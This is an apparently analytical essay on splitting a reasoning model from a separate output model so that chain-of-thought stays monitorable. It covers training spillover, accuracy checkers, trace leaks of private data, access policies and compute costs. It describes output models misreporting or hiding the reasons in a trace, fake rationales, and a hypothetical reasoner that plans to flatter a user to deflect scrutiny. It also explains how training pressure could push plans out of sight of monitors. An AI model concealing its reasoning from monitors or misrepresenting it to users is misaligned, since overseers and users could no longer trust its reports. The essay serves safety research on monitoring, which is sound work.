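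Every useful answer leaves out most of a trace that runs to thousands of tokens, so the developer has to say which omissions matter. A workable standard might be that an omission matters if the user would rely on the answer less after learning what was left out. By this standard the professor's remark matters, but the output penalty in the example trains the output model to leave it out, and the checker would then flag every output that did. abramdemski objected to a variant of the design that deliberately trained the system to be deceptive, and compared checking for deception afterward to checking whether a rigged coin had landed on heads. A developer with good reasons to keep something out of the output can ask for a less misleading omission. For example, the output model could answer B and add that it can't give the full basis for the answer, which avoids the penalty without suggesting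 that a derivation exists.

Most flags could also be wrong if misreports are rare. Suppose 2% of outputs misreport the trace, and the checker catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of accurate outputs. Only about 27% of its flags would be correct. Developers could accept this if a flag led to a second check, but not if it blocked the answer.

Li and colleagues tried to make the output agree with the trace automatically by having the model write a new answer to match the trace's conclusion, but accuracy fell on both sets of multiple-choice questions. They attribute the drop to the user's pressure, which had put the wrong option into the trace alongside the right one. The trace was therefore useful for detecting a mismatch but unreliable for repairing it.

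The check can find only what appears in at least one of the two texts. In Young's study, the hint appeared in neither text in 11.8% of cases, and a checker would mark those outputs as accurate. Anthropic's figures, from a stricter test of older models, suggest that the share could be far higher.

### Rewarding accurate reports

Detecting misrepresentation doesn't remove the incentives behind it, so a developer might add the checker's verdict to the reward. This can bring back the pressure on the reasoning trace that separating the models was meant to remove.

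Suppose the output model has learned never to mention the professor, so the output penalty no longer affects the reasoner. Now the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the output leaves out a reason that the trace gives. After an open trace, the output model can mention the professor and lose 1, or leave the professor out and lose 0.5. After a silent trace it loses nothing, because the trace contains nothing for it to omit. If the reasoner also trains on this reward and half of its traces are open, the gradient on openness is

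0.25 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.125

This is nearly as strong as the −0.15 at the start of training. A heavier accuracy penalty makes things worse. If the penalty for an omission were 2, the output model would learn to mention the professor and lose 1, and the gradient would be 0.25 × (0 − 1) = −0.25. The output would then be honest about open traces, but training would be removing them. This is conditional spillover again, caused here by the accuracy score.

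Rewarding admissions instead of penalising omissions encourages openness but creates a worse incentive. With a bonus of 1.5 for each leak that the output discloses, an open trace followed by an admission scores 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, compared with 1 for a silent trace. But a reasoner that ignores the professor and solves the question honestly also scores only 1, so the bonus trains the system to use leaks in order to disclose them.

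Reward targeting prevents both effects if the accuracy score trains only the output model. Freezing the reasoner, as Kim and Lee did with their solver, also prevents them. A developer can also sample several outputs for the same trace and compare them only with one another. The output model then learns to report whatever trace it receives and gets no higher reward for receiving an easier one.

Even then, the checker's judgments can affect the reasoner in two ways. First, the checker has to read the trace, which the graders at OpenAI and Anthropic did by accident, so a single mistake in where its score is sent would amount to grading traces directly. Second, a developer that compares several versions of a reasoner and keeps the one whose complete system raises the fewest flags will tend to keep one that writes less down, even if its traces were never rewarded or penalized.

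The accuracy score is also only as reliable as the checker that produces it. An output model trained against a checker will learn to write what the checker accepts, which may be an explanation that repeats phrases from the trace but changes their importance. To guard against this, a developer could keep a second checker out of training and use it only for measurement.

### Showing users the trace

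If users could read the trace, they wouldn't have to depend on the output model's account of it. Someone who saw that the reasoner had given B a 60% probability because of the professor's remark could discount a confident answer. Reading the trace may be worth the effort for a user with a lot at stake, such as a doctor or an auditor, but most people won't read 4,000 tokens to check a one-letter answer.

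Publishing the traces also gives the company a reason to tidy them, which would make them less useful to the monitor. If people rated the system after reading its traces, their ratings would reward a reasoner that wrote more presentable ones. Publication helps users only if the traces are informative. Someone who read the fake rationales that Anthropic found would come away more convinced of the wrong answer.

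Kokotajlo later suggested adding a third model, a summarizer, which would give users an account of the reasoning short enough to read. The summarizer can make the same four errors as the output model. But because the output model is already trained to please people, a developer could train the summarizer for accuracy alone. Users could then compare two accounts of the same trace from models with different incentives. The developer would have to avoid training the reasoner on the summarizer's score, for the reasons given above.

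## Objectionable content in reasoning that users do not see

An output penalty is based only on what the output model writes, and with reward targeting it isn't applied to the reasoner. A trace that insults the user, copies a stranger's medical record or works out how to make a poison therefore gets the same reward as a clean one if both lead to the same task score. This is partly intentional, since pressure that removed the insults could also remove plans to cheat from the trace. But it also allows the system to produce text, hidden from users, that its developer would never publish.

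Some safety training for single models already judges harm by the answer alone. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), a moderation tool scores the model's answer to a dangerous request without rating the reasoning trace. The trace has to follow the right format, but the reward does not directly penalize its content.

### Content that training leaves alone and content that it adds

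A trace may contain objectionable content because the model already wrote that way and training didn't discourage it, or because training made the content more common. The gradient from the leaked-answer example can separate these causes. Let q be the share of traces with some kind of objectionable content, A the average task reward after those traces, and B the average after the others. Under reward targeting,

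gradient on the logit for the content = q × (1 − q) × (A − B)

In one hypothetical case, the reasoner calls the user lazy for passing on the professor's remark. The system answers B with or without the insult, so the gradient is zero and training leaves insults about as common as before. In a second hypothetical case, a hospital's patient portal tells patients when a doctor will see them. The reasoner gets the time right in 95% of cases when it copies other patients' full records into its trace, and in 85% when it doesn't. If half of the traces contain copied records, the gradient is 0.25 × (0.95 − 0.85) = +0.025, and training makes the copying more common.

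In a single model, an output penalty could also move content from the answer into the trace. If a calculation with another patient's data helps the model but is penalised in the output, the model gets the most reward by doing the calculation in its trace. Separate weights and reward targeting stop the penalty from having this effect, because it no longer trains the reasoner. However, the task reward still reinforces any content that helps with the task.

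There is much better evidence that training leaves objectionable content in the reasoning than that it moves content there. Almost all measurements compare a finished model's traces with its answers, so they can't show what training added. *HarmThoughts* (2026) warns that supervising only outputs may let unsafe reasoning persist behind safe-looking answers, but it bases this on earlier work. To test whether training moves objectionable content into the reasoning, researchers would have to train the same reasoner with and without an output penalty and count such content in its traces at the start and end of each run.

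In the nearest experiments, by Drori and colleagues, penalising content in the outputs of single models made it rarer in their traces too, rather than moving it there. This feedback spillover may therefore be reducing the objectionable content in the traces of today's single models. If so, a split that stopped the spillover would leave more of it in the trace, even if training moved none there. Nobody appears to have measured this for insults, private data or dangerous instructions.

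### How traces compare with answers

Studies of harmful requests mostly find that reasoning traces are less safe than final answers. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found this in DeepSeek's R1 models. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites that paper and a second study with the same finding, and reports that both identify unsafe thoughts as the main cause of unsafe answers. In a split system, the output model reads the whole trace, so if the trace contains working instructions for a poison, the output model needs only to copy them.

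Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a larger count in *TRACE*. They sent 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe, to Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and versions of both already edited to suppress refusals. Three other language models judged each text by majority vote, labelling 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers unsafe. In one case, a user asked how to hide mace from airport security. The model's trace described ways to do so, but the model refused in its answer.

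The near-equal totals are weak evidence about ordinary models, because the edited models rarely refuse, so their traces and answers are both likely to be unsafe. The totals also don't show how often an unsafe trace came with a safe answer, since safe traces with unsafe answers could offset those cases. Wu and colleagues kept only 5,000 of a possible 7,972 pairs, because the rest lacked a trace or an answer.

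The gap is easier to see with private data. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested Apertus, an open-weight Swiss model, and five other model families. Each system prompt described a service such as a hospital portal or a tax office, included invented records of three people, and forbade the model to give the logged-in user anyone else's data. The user then tried to get another person's record, for instance by quoting a wrong social security number and asking the model to correct it.

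Four of the families have a reasoning mode, and all four sometimes put protected data in the trace while keeping it out of the answer. This happened in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model. Reasoning reduced leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked data in the trace or the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked data in its answers, but half of its replies exposed a record when the trace was included. For Apertus 8B, reasoning raised leaks in the answers from 69% to 79%, and 87% of replies exposed data in the trace or the answer. Gemma 4 exposed records in only 16% of replies at 12 billion parameters and 3% at 31 billion, so a high rate isn't inevitable.

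Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning didn't significantly reduce trace-only leaks in any of them. Olmo 3 7B Think copied protected records into up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) similarly found, in 200 annotated cases, that models with access to private data tended to use it freely and repeatedly in their traces, despite instructions to be discreet. Most of these leaks were mechanical recollection, which is consistent with models writing such content by habit.

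Reasoning may also help a model assemble private facts that no single source contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested four models on 1,000 cases in which an agent could combine pieces of information into a sensitive conclusion. Turning reasoning on reduced the share of answers that leaked the conclusion from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some reasoning traces contained a conclusion that the answer withheld.

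A trace-only leak harms someone only if an unauthorised person reads the trace. The hospital already holds the record, so the rates above measure how much would be exposed if the trace were. But an answer can also reveal what is in the trace without quoting it. When Otroshi Shahreza asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B checked the record in its reasoning and then refused to answer for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those without one. If one person in ten has such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that the person asked about has one from 10% to 25%. An output model that reads the diagnosis in the reasoner's trace could reveal it the same way.

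### The case for leaving traces alone

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares a model's reasoning trace to private thoughts, which nobody punishes. When OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something sketchy, a monitor got more information from the new trace each model produced while answering than from the reply alone. Training that made traces reveal less could remove this advantage.

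Even private data in a trace can be useful to a monitor. Qwen3 32B leaked diagnoses in its refusals, and a developer can see why from traces in which the model looks up the diagnosis before refusing. If training had taught the model to leave the diagnosis out of its trace, its refusals could have leaked just as much without the traces showing why.

The rival approach trains the model to produce safe traces. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a judging model gives half a point if the trace identifies every key risk in a request and another half if the trace contains nothing harmful, including speculation about materials or techniques. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes scoring the trace's safety separately from the answer's. It multiplies the trace's safety score by a second score, which is higher the earlier the model recognises harmful intent and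 zero if it never does.

These methods should reduce the harm if a trace leaks, but they put training pressure on the reasoning, which OpenAI advises against. Under the half-point rule, a reasoner that plans to help with a dangerous request loses reward for writing the plan down and can avoid that loss by leaving the plan out of the trace. Under the multiplied score, a reasoner could learn to open every trace with a warning, whatever it does next.

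Training only against content that seems useless to a monitor, such as copied identity numbers, would be less risky than training for general politeness. But Guan and colleagues found that even a penalty on a few topics can damage monitorability, so a developer would have to look for narrow effects. The developer could instead mask the numbers in stored traces after the reasoner has written them, which avoids the training risk.

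### Where hidden content can cause harm

Users can't object to reasoning they never see. Suppose the reasoning model writes that a user responds well to flattery, then outlines a plan to use it so that the user stops asking about a weak argument. The user sees a friendly answer, and only the monitor could connect it to the plan. The argument for tolerating such content therefore depends on a monitor reading the traces and somebody acting on what it finds.

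Existing tools for detecting unsafe text are less reliable on traces. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reported that moderation tools were poor at detecting risks hidden in traces, and noted that traces are longer than answers and full of false starts and contradictions. Wu and colleagues compared 18 such tools by F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts a tool catches with the share of its flags that are right. Fourteen of the 18 did worse on traces than on either prompts or answers. Some did much worse, such as Qwen3Guard-4B, which scored 83% on answers and 72% on traces, but the best tool fell only from 86% to 84%.

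Tolerating objectionable text also makes monitoring harder. Suppose 1% of traces contain a plan to do harm and another 20% contain ugly or private text that leads to no harmful action. If a tool flags all of them, only 1 in 21 flags, or about 5%, will identify a harmful plan. The monitor therefore has to judge what the system is about to do, which a filter for bad language or personal data can't do.

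*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) shows that outsiders may be able to obtain a trace even when the provider hides it. Traces can also leak through ordinary use. Otroshi Shahreza removed another person's record from the conversation, left the earlier trace in the history and asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 such conversations. Some commercial systems also reuse earlier reasoning, and OpenAI makes this the default from GPT-5.6 onwards. In a split system, the output model already reads the trace in the first turn, so it could repeat a record in its first response.

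Actions taken during reasoning are harder to undo than text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for companies that run its open-weight models, notes that these models can call tools as part of the trace. Suppose the reasoner in the hospital portal searches the web for a diagnosis code and includes the patient's name in the query. The search company would have the data before the output model wrote anything, so even a perfect filter on the final output would come too late.

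A developer could allow only the output model to call tools, so that every action appears in the text the developer already filters. If the reasoner can call tools itself, the monitor has to approve each call before it runs. A nightly review of stored traces would find the hospital's search only after it had run, when the hospital could do no more than tell the patient.

### What developers show users

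The largest American developers now withhold raw reasoning traces from users of their hosted models. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns Claude's raw trace. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty field by default. Anthropic says that it summarises traces partly to prevent misuse, and that the main benefit of omitting the summary is that the answer starts sooner. Some of its models may also refuse requests to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

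Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. According to its earlier guide *extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned full traces, and customers who in rare cases needed full traces from Claude 4 models could contact the sales team. That policy would have let customers check the reasoning directly, including any objectionable parts.

OpenAI likewise withholds raw traces from its hosted models and provides summaries to customers who request them. Customers may have to verify their organisation before they can get summaries from its latest models. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only a summary. OpenAI also deletes stored reasoning from a conversation in some cases, such as when a customer switches to another model family, to guard against distillation (training one model on another's text). Google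 lets customers switch on summaries of Gemini's "raw thoughts".

The essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues that OpenAI had two incentives to hide o1's reasoning traces. Disclosure would have created pressure to moderate the traces in training, and competitors could have trained their own models on them. The first incentive supports monitoring, but the second would apply just as strongly to traces that no one monitors, so secrecy doesn't show that a company is using its traces for safety.

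Anyone who runs an open-weight model, including a user at home, can read its raw trace. OpenAI provides this access in gpt-oss for analysis and safety research. It tells companies not to show the trace to end users, since it may contain harmful content or reveal the company's own instructions to the model. It recommends showing a summary instead, as ChatGPT does, with the summarizer blocking harmful content. DeepSeek, by contrast, showed R1's full traces to all users of its own service, which the essay describes as a hugely popular feature.

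### How accurate the summaries are

Few people outside the companies can check a summary, since doing so requires the trace. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* compares some of these summaries with the hidden traces, which were about five times as long, and shows that some summaries were misleading. One described the model as deriving a result independently when it had only checked the result, which would give a reader more confidence in the answer than the trace did. Another covered only a closing passage about how to format the answer and contained no mathematics. These examples show that serious errors occur, but not how common they are.

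A summary can also reveal too much. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) tested whether models would keep a secret from users who didn't have the right password. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed confidential information to these users in its answers, but its reasoning summaries often contained passwords. In those cases, the summarizer had shortened the reasoning without removing the password, so a user who could read the summary didn't need a clever request to get it.

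A developer could improve on this without publishing any traces by giving outside reviewers a random sample of traces with their summaries and publishing the rates of missing steps, invented steps and exposed secrets. The sample should include ordinary requests as well as mathematics problems, because a motive left out of a summary is harder to notice than a missing step in a calculation.

### Who can see what

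The main replies to the case against hidden content differ in who would have access to that content. Every row of the table except the last applies to a model that its developer hosts.

| Arrangement | Developer | User | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trace only | Full trace | Output | Output |
| Summarizer that redacts | Full trace | Output and edited summary | Output and edited summary |
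| Access for auditors | Full trace | Output | Full traces from a sample |
| Monitoring of all tool use | Full trace and alerts | Output | Output, and alerts if the developer shares them |
| Open weights | Nothing from other people's copies | Whatever the operator shows | Full traces from their own copy |

A separate summarizer tells users the most about the reasoning without making them read thousands of tokens, but it is difficult to identify what it should remove. When Wu and colleagues asked their tools to quote the unsafe passage in a trace, the best one scored under 15% for overlap with the passages annotators had marked. Some of the mismatch may be harmless, because a trace can contain several unsafe passages and the tool may quote a different one. For personal data, *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared several filters and found that none worked best for every model. A large language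 model caught the most, a smaller specialised one gave the best protection when the researchers weighted the data by risk, and both had trouble with some models, including DeepSeek-R1.

The hospital has an advantage here because it knows which records it must protect. It could search every summary for the names and numbers in them before a patient sees the summary. This would stop an exact copy, but Otroshi Shahreza found that models often reason in English and translate French, German or Italian records. A search for the original diagnosis would miss the translation. It would also miss a sentence saying that another patient is older than the reader, which partly reveals a birth date.

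*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes graduated access. Companies that use AI in critical work would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decision processes they can audit. This would fill a gap, because even a leading developer can't get full traces from some rivals' models. When OpenAI compared the monitorability of its own models with that of others, it had to leave out models that return only summaries. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking, which all gave access to full traces.

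The hospital could receive full traces from its portal without learning anything new about its patients, but an outside auditor would learn private details about them. The developer would have to mask names and numbers first, or ask the auditor to work inside the hospital's systems. If auditors mark a company down for every insult or disturbing idea in its traces, the company has a reason to train them away, and the next auditor will find less evidence of any problem. Auditors should judge what the system did with such content, and whether the monitor noticed when it led to harm.

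Monitoring every workload that uses tools addresses the hospital's web search, provided the monitor reads the trace before each call. But it gives the user no way to check an answer, so it can't replace a summary or an audit. Covering every workload is also difficult. OpenAI lets some customers use its models without the company retaining their data, and returns the reasoning to them in encrypted form. For those customers, the monitor has to work while the request is running, because OpenAI will have no stored trace. With open weights, the operator has to run the monitor, and the developer can't tell whether anyone does.

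## Latency, compute and capability costs, and whether developers adopt the design

Kokotajlo long expected the overhead of his design to deter companies from adopting it, although he had never tried to calculate it. The researchers who tested the design gave him an upper bound on the extra compute, and recent work on running several models together helps to refine that bound. A carefully built system seems to need only modest extra compute. The loss of capability is harder to estimate because the closest tests used models that had not been trained to work as a pair.

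### Where the extra cost comes from

Separating the reasoning model from the output model takes more memory. Companies keep a model's weights in their chips' fast memory so that it can answer quickly, and this design has two sets of weights. A service with millions of users can run the output model on separate machines and keep them busy with different people's answers. But a hospital that runs one copy of the system on its own hardware has to set aside memory for a second model that is idle most of the time.

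The rest of the added latency and compute comes from the output model having to process the prompt and the trace. As a transformer processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that later tokens can use them. When a single model finishes its trace, it already has the cache for the whole text and can begin the answer at once. An output model with different weights would compute different keys and values for the same text, so it has to process all of it before writing anything. This step, called prefill, is much faster per token than writing because the text already exists and the model can process its tokens in parallel.

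Two models of equal size need at most twice the compute of a single model. The researchers derived this bound by imagining a wasteful system in which both models process every token and the system keeps the next token from whichever model's turn it is, so each token takes two passes instead of one. If the output model is a tenth of the reasoner's size, the same argument gives a bound of about 1.1 times. The researchers expected the true figure to be well below the bound. Their training runs with the judge penalty took 30% longer than single-model runs for the same number of attempts, with two models of equal size and no optimisation. Those runs used a small model on short terminal tasks, so they are weak evidence about the cost of a commercial service.

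### One answer and a long task

Two illustrative cases show how much the added latency depends on the way the system runs. Both assume the output model reads 10,000 tokens per second.

If a user sends a 1,000-token prompt and the reasoner writes an 8,000-token trace, the output model has to read 9,000 tokens before it answers. At 10,000 tokens per second, the answer starts 0.9 seconds later than a single model's would. If the reasoner writes 100 tokens per second, the trace takes 80 seconds, so the output model adds about 1% to the wait. A developer could avoid most of this delay by having the output model read the trace as the reasoner writes it, but that wouldn't reduce the compute used.

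In the second case, an agent works through a task with 50 hand-overs, and each adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and results. If each model keeps its own cache, the output model reads only the new tokens each time, which makes 50 × 2,000 = 100,000. If it starts afresh at every hand-over, it rereads everything so far:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2,550,000

| Case | Tokens the output model reads | Reading time |
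|---|---|---|
| One answer | 9,000 | 0.9 seconds |
| 50 hand-overs, cache kept | 100,000 | 10 seconds |
| 50 hand-overs, fresh start each time | 2,550,000 | 4 minutes 15 seconds |

If a model loses its cache at each hand-over, it must reread all the earlier text, so doubling the number of hand-overs nearly quadruples the number of tokens it processes. The bound of twice the compute also no longer holds, because it assumes that both models keep their caches. In this task, a single model with a cache would process about 100,000 tokens, while the split system would process about 2.65 million even if only the output model lost its cache.

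According to *KVCOMM* (2025), each agent in a typical multi-agent system still processes its whole context from scratch (a full prefill) at every turn. *Learning Agent Execution for KV-Cache Management in Agentic Serving* (2026) describes one cause: the serving software discards an idle agent's cache when other agents fill the memory. An output model is idle while the reasoner works, so its cache would be a likely candidate for removal. This problem is easier to solve in a split system than in the many agent systems that can't predict which agent will run next. The output model always follows the reasoner, so the software can keep the output model's cache ready.

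Keeping the cache takes memory. Jeon, Ha and Kim tested a system in which three specialised versions of an 8-billion-parameter model passed a growing record of the task between them. Each version kept its own cache, and the system ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte chip at about 66,000 tokens.

### What the output model loses at the hand-over

When a single model writes the answer, it can draw on everything in its cache, including results it never put into words, whereas a separate output model receives only the reasoning model's text. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) name this loss of information, along with delay, as a drawback of having models communicate in text.

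Separating the models seems to lose little accuracy when the answer is short. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three reasoning models write traces and four weaker models, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, answer from them. With the full trace, the weaker models came within 0.17 points of the reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics, 0.46 on a broad multiple-choice test and 3.63 on logic grids, averaged over all pairs. Without it, they were far behind. For example, SmolLM3-3B solved 10% of the logic grids by itself, while the reasoning models solved 80% to 96%. Some of the gap that remained on the grids with the trace came from answers in the wrong format, which training should be able to fix.

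The mathematics result depends on the trace stating the answer. When the weaker models had to answer at once from a partial trace, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the trace had given the number, so the output model in these cases was copying. Copying is enough when the answer is a single number, but the result does not show how well an output model would write a long explanation or a program from another model's notes.

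Coding tools provide some evidence about longer outputs. In September 2024, the open-source programming assistant aider introduced a two-model mode in which an "architect" describes the solution and an "editor" turns that description into file edits. OpenAI's first reasoning models solved problems well but often failed to produce edits in the required format. The table gives some pass rates from aider's *Separating code reasoning and editing* (2024).

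| Architect | Editor | Pair | Architect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | o1-mini or DeepSeek | 85.0% | 79.7% |
| o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 75.2% | 71.4% |

Two models also improved when paired with themselves, so part of the gain came from doing the work in two steps rather than from using a second set of weights. The best pairs were probably too slow for interactive use, because the editor rewrote whole files.

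By January 2025 the advantage of pairing models had narrowed. On a newer benchmark, aider (2025) reported 64.0% for DeepSeek-R1 with Sonnet as editor and 56.9% for R1 alone, but pairing o1 with Sonnet brought no improvement over o1 alone. The benchmark run cost $13.29 for the R1 pair, $5.42 for R1, and $186.50 for o1.

The editor in these tests received the architect's finished answer but not its trace. Other users had tried feeding R1's raw trace to Sonnet, and their results appeared to be worse, according to aider. Mind & Face may have the same problem, because its output model also reads raw traces. But the comparison was informal, and Sonnet had not been trained to read R1's traces.

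*SWE-Edit* is a later version of the same idea, in which a main agent does the reasoning, one helper model finds the relevant code, and another makes the edits from a high-level plan. On a benchmark of real software problems, this raised the share solved by 2.1% and cut the cost by 17.9%. The helpers work in separate, nearly empty contexts, so long files stay out of the main agent's context. A design whose output model has to read the whole trace doesn't get this saving.

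### Training two models on one reward

In a split system, one reward trains two models. If the output model garbles the reasoner's correct conclusions one time in five, training treats those good traces as failures. Good traces still get more reward than bad ones on average, but the difference is a fifth smaller and the signal is noisier. A single model can also garble its conclusions, though a smaller output model would probably do so more often early in training. This kind of problem may partly explain the lost reward on the hint task.

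A developer can reduce the noise by sampling several outputs for each trace and giving the reasoner their average score. In the example, the variance of the reward after a good trace falls from 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 with one output to 0.04 with four. If a trace has 8,000 tokens and each output has 500, the three extra outputs add about 18% to the text the system generates. When all four outputs fail, the developer still can't tell whether the trace was wrong or the output model failed to follow it. Scoring the conclusion in the trace would show which, but a grader would then have to read the trace, which the design is supposed to avoid.

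For tasks with tools, developers must also choose which model writes the commands. If the output model writes them, the system needs a hand-over at every step, as in the second case above. A badly written command can then mislead the reasoner for the rest of the task, and the output model gets more chances to learn hacks of its own. If the reasoner writes the commands, the output model only composes the final message, so there is a single hand-over at the end. This uses less compute and doesn't interrupt the reasoning. However, a developer who penalises unwanted commands is then penalising the reasoner, and its traces lose the protection that the split was meant to give them.

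### A smaller output model or a shorter hand-over

The simplest way to save money is to use a small output model. Results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that even a model with a few billion parameters can extract the conclusion from a reasoning trace, but small models also tend to repeat the trace's last line when it is wrong. Choosing both models from the same family probably helps. *CoT-X* (2025) tested 64 pairings of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models on questions from Japanese medical licensing exams and found that reasoning transferred most reliably within a family.

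*CoT-X* also shortens the trace before handing it over. It divides the trace into segments, scores their importance, keeps the best ones that fit a limit of 64 to 1,024 tokens, and writes bridging sentences between them. With the same limit, this raised accuracy by up to 40.5% compared with cutting the trace off. In a chatbot, though, it would add more delay than it removes. Reducing the 8,000-token trace to 512 tokens would save about 0.75 seconds of reading, but writing 512 tokens takes about 5 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. Compression is more useful when many models reuse the same trace, which is what *CoT-X* is for, whereas a chatbot normally uses each trace once.

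An option that uses less compute is to have the reasoner end with a short conclusion and pass on only that, as Aider's architect does. This would also weaken conditional spillover. In the leaked-answer example, if the conclusion is just "B" whether the trace is open or silent, the output model is equally likely to mention the professor, and the pressure against openness disappears. But the output model then can't explain the real reasons even if the developer wants it to, so it has to invent any explanation it gives. Unless the developer added reward targeting, the penalty would also still affect how the reasoner words its conclusion, and the same weights write the rest of the trace.

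### Sharing most of the weights

Instead of storing two full models, a developer can store one and add a small adapter for each role. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + A × B

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many, so the second set of weights takes almost no memory.

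The reasoner and the output model remain separate under this change if each has its own A and B and W₀ stays frozen. The penalty on the output's tokens then changes only the output model's adapter, so there is still no parametric spillover.

The fastest version makes the reasoner and the output model less separate. Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026), in *LRAgent*, tested two ways for a planning, an acting and a reviewing adapter to share a cache. In the first, the adapters share only the part of the cache that comes from W₀. At about 34,000 tokens, this reduced the total wait for first tokens from 38.9 to 23.9 seconds, and average accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points. In the second, the adapters also share the matrix A, but each keeps its own B. This reduced the wait to 9.2 seconds, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. But when A is shared, a penalty on the output changes weights that the reasoner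 also uses. A developer could freeze A early and train only the two B matrices, but Jeon and colleagues were studying speed and didn't test how this affects traces.

A different kind of adapter could avoid this rereading. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes an adapter that takes effect only from a certain point in the text. Before that point, the keys and values match the original model's, so the adapted model can reuse the existing cache. The original model could be the reasoner, and the adapter could switch on when the trace ends. This would remove almost all of the 0.9 seconds in the first case. The reasoner would still have to read each output before the next turn, because it can't reuse the cache built while the adapter was on. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) reports significant savings in prefill time from a serving system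 built for such adapters.

This version suits a developer who freezes the reasoner before applying the output penalty. However, the output model works from the reasoner's own keys and values, which may contain information that the reasoner computed but did not include in its text. Single models also have this weakness, which a full split removes. If the developer later resumes training the reasoner, the output's probability will depend on the reasoner's weights through the cache, so the output penalty will affect the reasoner again unless the training code blocks it.

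### Passing internal states instead of text

Other researchers want models to exchange internal states instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of 18 such methods, reports that papers claim latency reductions of 2 to 24 times, but cautions that the figures aren't comparable. Half of the methods pass KV caches, and most assume that both models share an underlying network. Some newer methods connect different models. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), when both models had seen the same input, translating one model's cache for the other gave more accurate answers than passing text on all three benchmarks of the kind the translator had trained on.

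*Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports that the first token arrives 12.2 times sooner when a Qwen3-8B model passes its cache to a Qwen3-4B model instead of text. Most of that saving would not carry over to a split system that keeps its trace. The text version was slow mainly because the larger model had to write a hint of up to 256 tokens before the smaller one could start. In Mind & Face, the reasoner has to write the trace anyway for the monitor, so passing the cache saves only the time the output model would spend reading the trace.

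*RelayCaching* (2026) keeps the text and reuses most of the key-value cache created when an agent wrote it. It reports reusing over 80% of the cache and producing the first token up to 4.7 times sooner, with answers of comparable quality. Reuse would be harder between two models with separately trained weights. *KVCOMM* notes that existing systems require identical architectures for reuse, and even models with the same architecture produce different keys and values if their weights differ. When Jeon and colleagues shared the whole cache between adapters without correction, accuracy fell by up to 5.3 points on average.

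It is also unclear how much the receiving model benefits from the states it receives. *Draft-KV* (2026) notes that earlier work concentrated on reusing and organising caches, and examines whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which cache it receives. If a cache from an unrelated question helped just as much, the gain would not come from the message.

A monitor can read everything the reasoner passes to the output model only if the trace is the only route between them. If a developer replaces the trace with internal states, the monitor has nothing to read. If the developer sends both, the answer may depend on information that isn't in the trace. Feeding the reasoner's final-layer states into the output model's first layer would be worse still, because the computation could then run through both networks without passing through text.

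### Whether developers will adopt the split

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have deployed the full two-model design, but a company that hides its reasoning traces could do so without announcing it.

Kokotajlo is optimistic because companies already run summarizers. He argued that a company already sending the raw trace to a second model might also let a second model write the answer. The summaries of Claude's reasoning give this some support, since a second model writes them and, according to Anthropic, adds minimal delay.

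Using a separate model to write answers is a bigger step than using one to summarize reasoning. If a summarizer fails, the answer is unaffected, and the reasoning model never receives the summary. An output model writes every answer, so any weakness in it makes the whole product worse, and the reasoning model has to process what it wrote before the next turn. Recent Claude models also return no summary by default, and a request without one presumably needs no second model.

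Competition discourages developers from adopting the split. The extra compute would mean higher prices or slower answers for customers, while the benefit is that the developer can monitor the model more easily. A rival that skipped the split could offer the same answers a little faster. Developers also have less reason to pay for a clearer view of misbehaviour if acting on it is expensive. abramdemski, discussing Kokotajlo's proposal, saw "a heavy financial incentive" for large labs to do little about worrying results from such models.

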